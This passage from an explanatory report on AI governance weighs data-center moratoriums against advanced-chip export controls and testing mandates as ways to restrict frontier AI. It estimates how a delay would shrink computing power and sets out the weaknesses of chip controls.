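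A third group accepts that governments may need to restrict AI but thinks restricting data centers is the wrong way to do it. Purser contrasts data centers with nuclear weapons, which require rare materials that governments can control. Data centers need land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips, and she thinks only advanced chips give governments much control. She favors stricter chip export controls and an AI safety institute with the power to require tests of frontier models. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, by Turner Lee and West, and Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) also call for oversight of the technology and the companies behind it.

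Controlling chips would affect frontier AI more directly and leave most other users of electricity alone. It could also have a larger effect. If a government delayed growth in the largest site's computing power by twelve months, the site would have only 30 percent of the computing power it would otherwise have had, given the seven-month doubling time. The equivalent figure for a delay in electrical power alone is 44 percent.

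Chip controls also have weaknesses. Sastry and colleagues warn that better algorithms and hardware could undermine them, that some dangerous models need little computing power, and that companies may find ways around the rules. They also warn that the controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power. Purser adds that prolonged export controls can push countries like China to develop their own chips. Export controls also do little about chips that companies have already installed, though a government could still limit the use of those chips through their power supply.
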